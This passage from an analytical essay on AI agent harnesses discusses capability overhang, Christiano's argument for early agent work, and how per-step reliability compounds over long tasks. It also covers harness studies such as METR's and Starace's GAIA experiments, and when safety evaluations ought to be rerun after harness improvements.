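If an overhang exists, one response is to use it up before models become more powerful. Paul Christiano argues for this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). At the time, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a great deal, a small extra investment could suddenly bring large gains. Christiano calls such neglected improvements "dry tinder". Working on agents early would use up some of these improvements while models were still weak, leaving fewer easy gains for later.

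Christiano guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, and considers anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. But time later is worth more, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments would take the risk more seriously. If *c* is the number of days regained and *v* is the value of a later day relative to one now, speeding up is worthwhile when

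*c* × *v* > 1

For technical research, Christiano guesses that *v* is about 2. With *c* at 0.5, the product is 1, so the gain and the loss cancel out. For policy, Christiano thinks the value of time rises faster, which favours early work. Christiano acknowledged that these were guesses and was hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents. The post's main recommendation was to share more information about what models and agents can do.

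*The Agency Overhang* also warns of a rapid release of unused ability but takes nearly the opposite position on how to respond. It recommends keeping results about agents' capabilities private and experimenting first with weak models. The disagreement is partly about *c*, which is high if work on agents mainly uses up a limited stock of easy improvements, but could be close to zero or negative if that work attracts money and researchers who then find further improvements. Christiano acknowledges this momentum objection but thinks the previous ten years of AI progress are evidence against it.

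Later events fit parts of Christiano's argument. AI companies now invest heavily in agents, which has largely ended the neglect that worried him. That may be one reason METR found so little difference between well-developed harnesses. But nobody knows how progress would have gone if developers had ignored agents until 2026, so we can't tell from these results how much the early work slowed later progress, if at all.

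Christiano also expected agents to remain collections of simple steps that people could read and understand. Critics expected developers to rely more on end-to-end training, and developers have since trained models on long tasks. Early work on harnesses may have reduced the risk of a sudden jump but done less to keep agents readable than Christiano hoped.

### How small gains compound

A long task can turn a small improvement into a large one. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the run. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. Half of all runs survive for

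*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

steps. This is about 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 138 when *p* is 0.995. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the length of task the agent can complete half the time, worth 3.6 months of trend. The next table shows the chance of finishing tasks of different lengths.

| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.5% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step |
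|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 70 | 49% | 70% | 93% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

A harness that halved the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% would raise the success rate on 10-step tasks by less than 5 points, which a small benchmark could easily miss. On 200-step tasks, it would nearly triple the success rate. If reliability per step rose from 99% to 99.9%, success on a 500-step plan would go from very unlikely to more likely than not. Each improvement could be gradual, but someone who tracked only the longest plan might think a new ability had suddenly appeared.

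Real errors don't follow this formula closely, because they aren't independent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's time horizon. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64.

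Many failures therefore seem to come from a specific ability the model lacks. A harness that reduces careless mistakes won't help much with those tasks. But one that supplies the missing ability could make many of them solvable at once, which is a more plausible route to a real jump than small gains in reliability. In Pokémon, for instance, Opus 4.6 was stuck for months because it failed to recognise floor switches. METR reports that time horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models see poorly. A harness that gave the agent the same information as text might remove much of that handicap, at least where a text version exists.

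Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If the agent or its harness catches and repairs a share *r* of them, the rate of fatal errors falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Ignoring the extra steps that repairs need, catching half of all mistakes at 99% reliability is as good as raising reliability to 99.5%. But saved mistakes can recur. When Claude noted the wrong side of a mountain as a building's location, the false note repeatedly caused the same error. A harness with memory can therefore make errors less or more persistent, depending on whether anything checks the notes.

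### Better harnesses after the safety test

Even gradual harness gains can leave a safety test out of date. Suppose again that the danger begins at 100 hours, and a developer releases a model with a measured horizon of 40 hours. The test result is reassuring only as long as nobody finds a harness, or a larger token budget, that multiplies the horizon by 2.5. Three smaller improvements that each raised the horizon by 36% would also be enough, if their effects multiplied.

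*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) examines how much one test can miss. It notes that METR considered the results in its original time-horizon paper reasonable lower bounds on what models can do. METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others.

Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing the web and reading files. One harness was a plain loop, another used a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before it acted. The table shows the gap between the best and worst harness for each model, with runs that ended in an error counted as wrong.

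| Model (Starace) | Gap on easier questions, in points | Gap on harder questions, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 13 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

A software fault affected some runs, mostly those using the two more elaborate harnesses. Without the affected runs, the gap for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions rises to 28 points. In these results, Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate harnesses than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Starace concludes that the gap between measured and possible performance won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

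The study probably overstates the effect of harness design. The plain loop had different web tools from the other two harnesses, which may explain some of its deficit. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which could make a written plan more useful than usual. And the best score minus the worst can never be negative, so chance alone produces some gap. The effect also varies between leading models, and GPT-5.5's gaps were small. Still, a score from a single harness can't be treated as an upper limit on what a model can do.

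Outside testers also tend to have less computing power than the companies. Mowshowitz quotes a loose estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as outside users do. If budgets matter as much elsewhere as they did in AISI's cybersecurity tests, a company could be using agents with much longer horizons than any measured in public tests, even if those agents run on a model that anyone can buy.

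### When to test again

Safety rules increasingly depend on test results. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies signed safety commitments for their most advanced models. Under an "if-then" commitment, a developer must take precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out in a call for research that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations. If a better harness makes an old model more capable, the developer may have to take those precautions without having done any new training.

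A rule that required new tests only after further training would miss this case. Testing at fixed intervals would catch it eventually, but a harness can spread in weeks. A rule could require a test after any major change to the harness, tools or token budget, but someone would have to decide what counts as major. A developer also can't test every harness that customers write, and if it has released the weights, it may never learn that a better harness exists.

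Full retests take at least a week or two. METR needs about 1,000 runs for each and doesn't have the capacity to test every new model, let alone every harness. As of May 2026, it had not published a horizon for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A quicker approach would be to rerun a small fixed set of long tasks whenever a promising harness appears, and repeat the full evaluation only if the score rises by more than chance would explain.

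Developers could also leave a margin for improvements they can't foresee. If they allowed for a threefold gain from later harnesses and took 100 hours as the limit, they would apply the precautions once a model's measured horizon reached about 33 hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, they would be acting 5.7 months earlier, a real disadvantage for a company in close competition. The gain AISI found from a larger token budget was more than threefold, so the initial test should also use a very large budget.

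Measuring AI in actual use avoids part of the problem, because the result reflects the harnesses and budgets that people really use. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. But few outsiders get such access, and this kind of measurement can detect the effect of a new harness only after people start using it.
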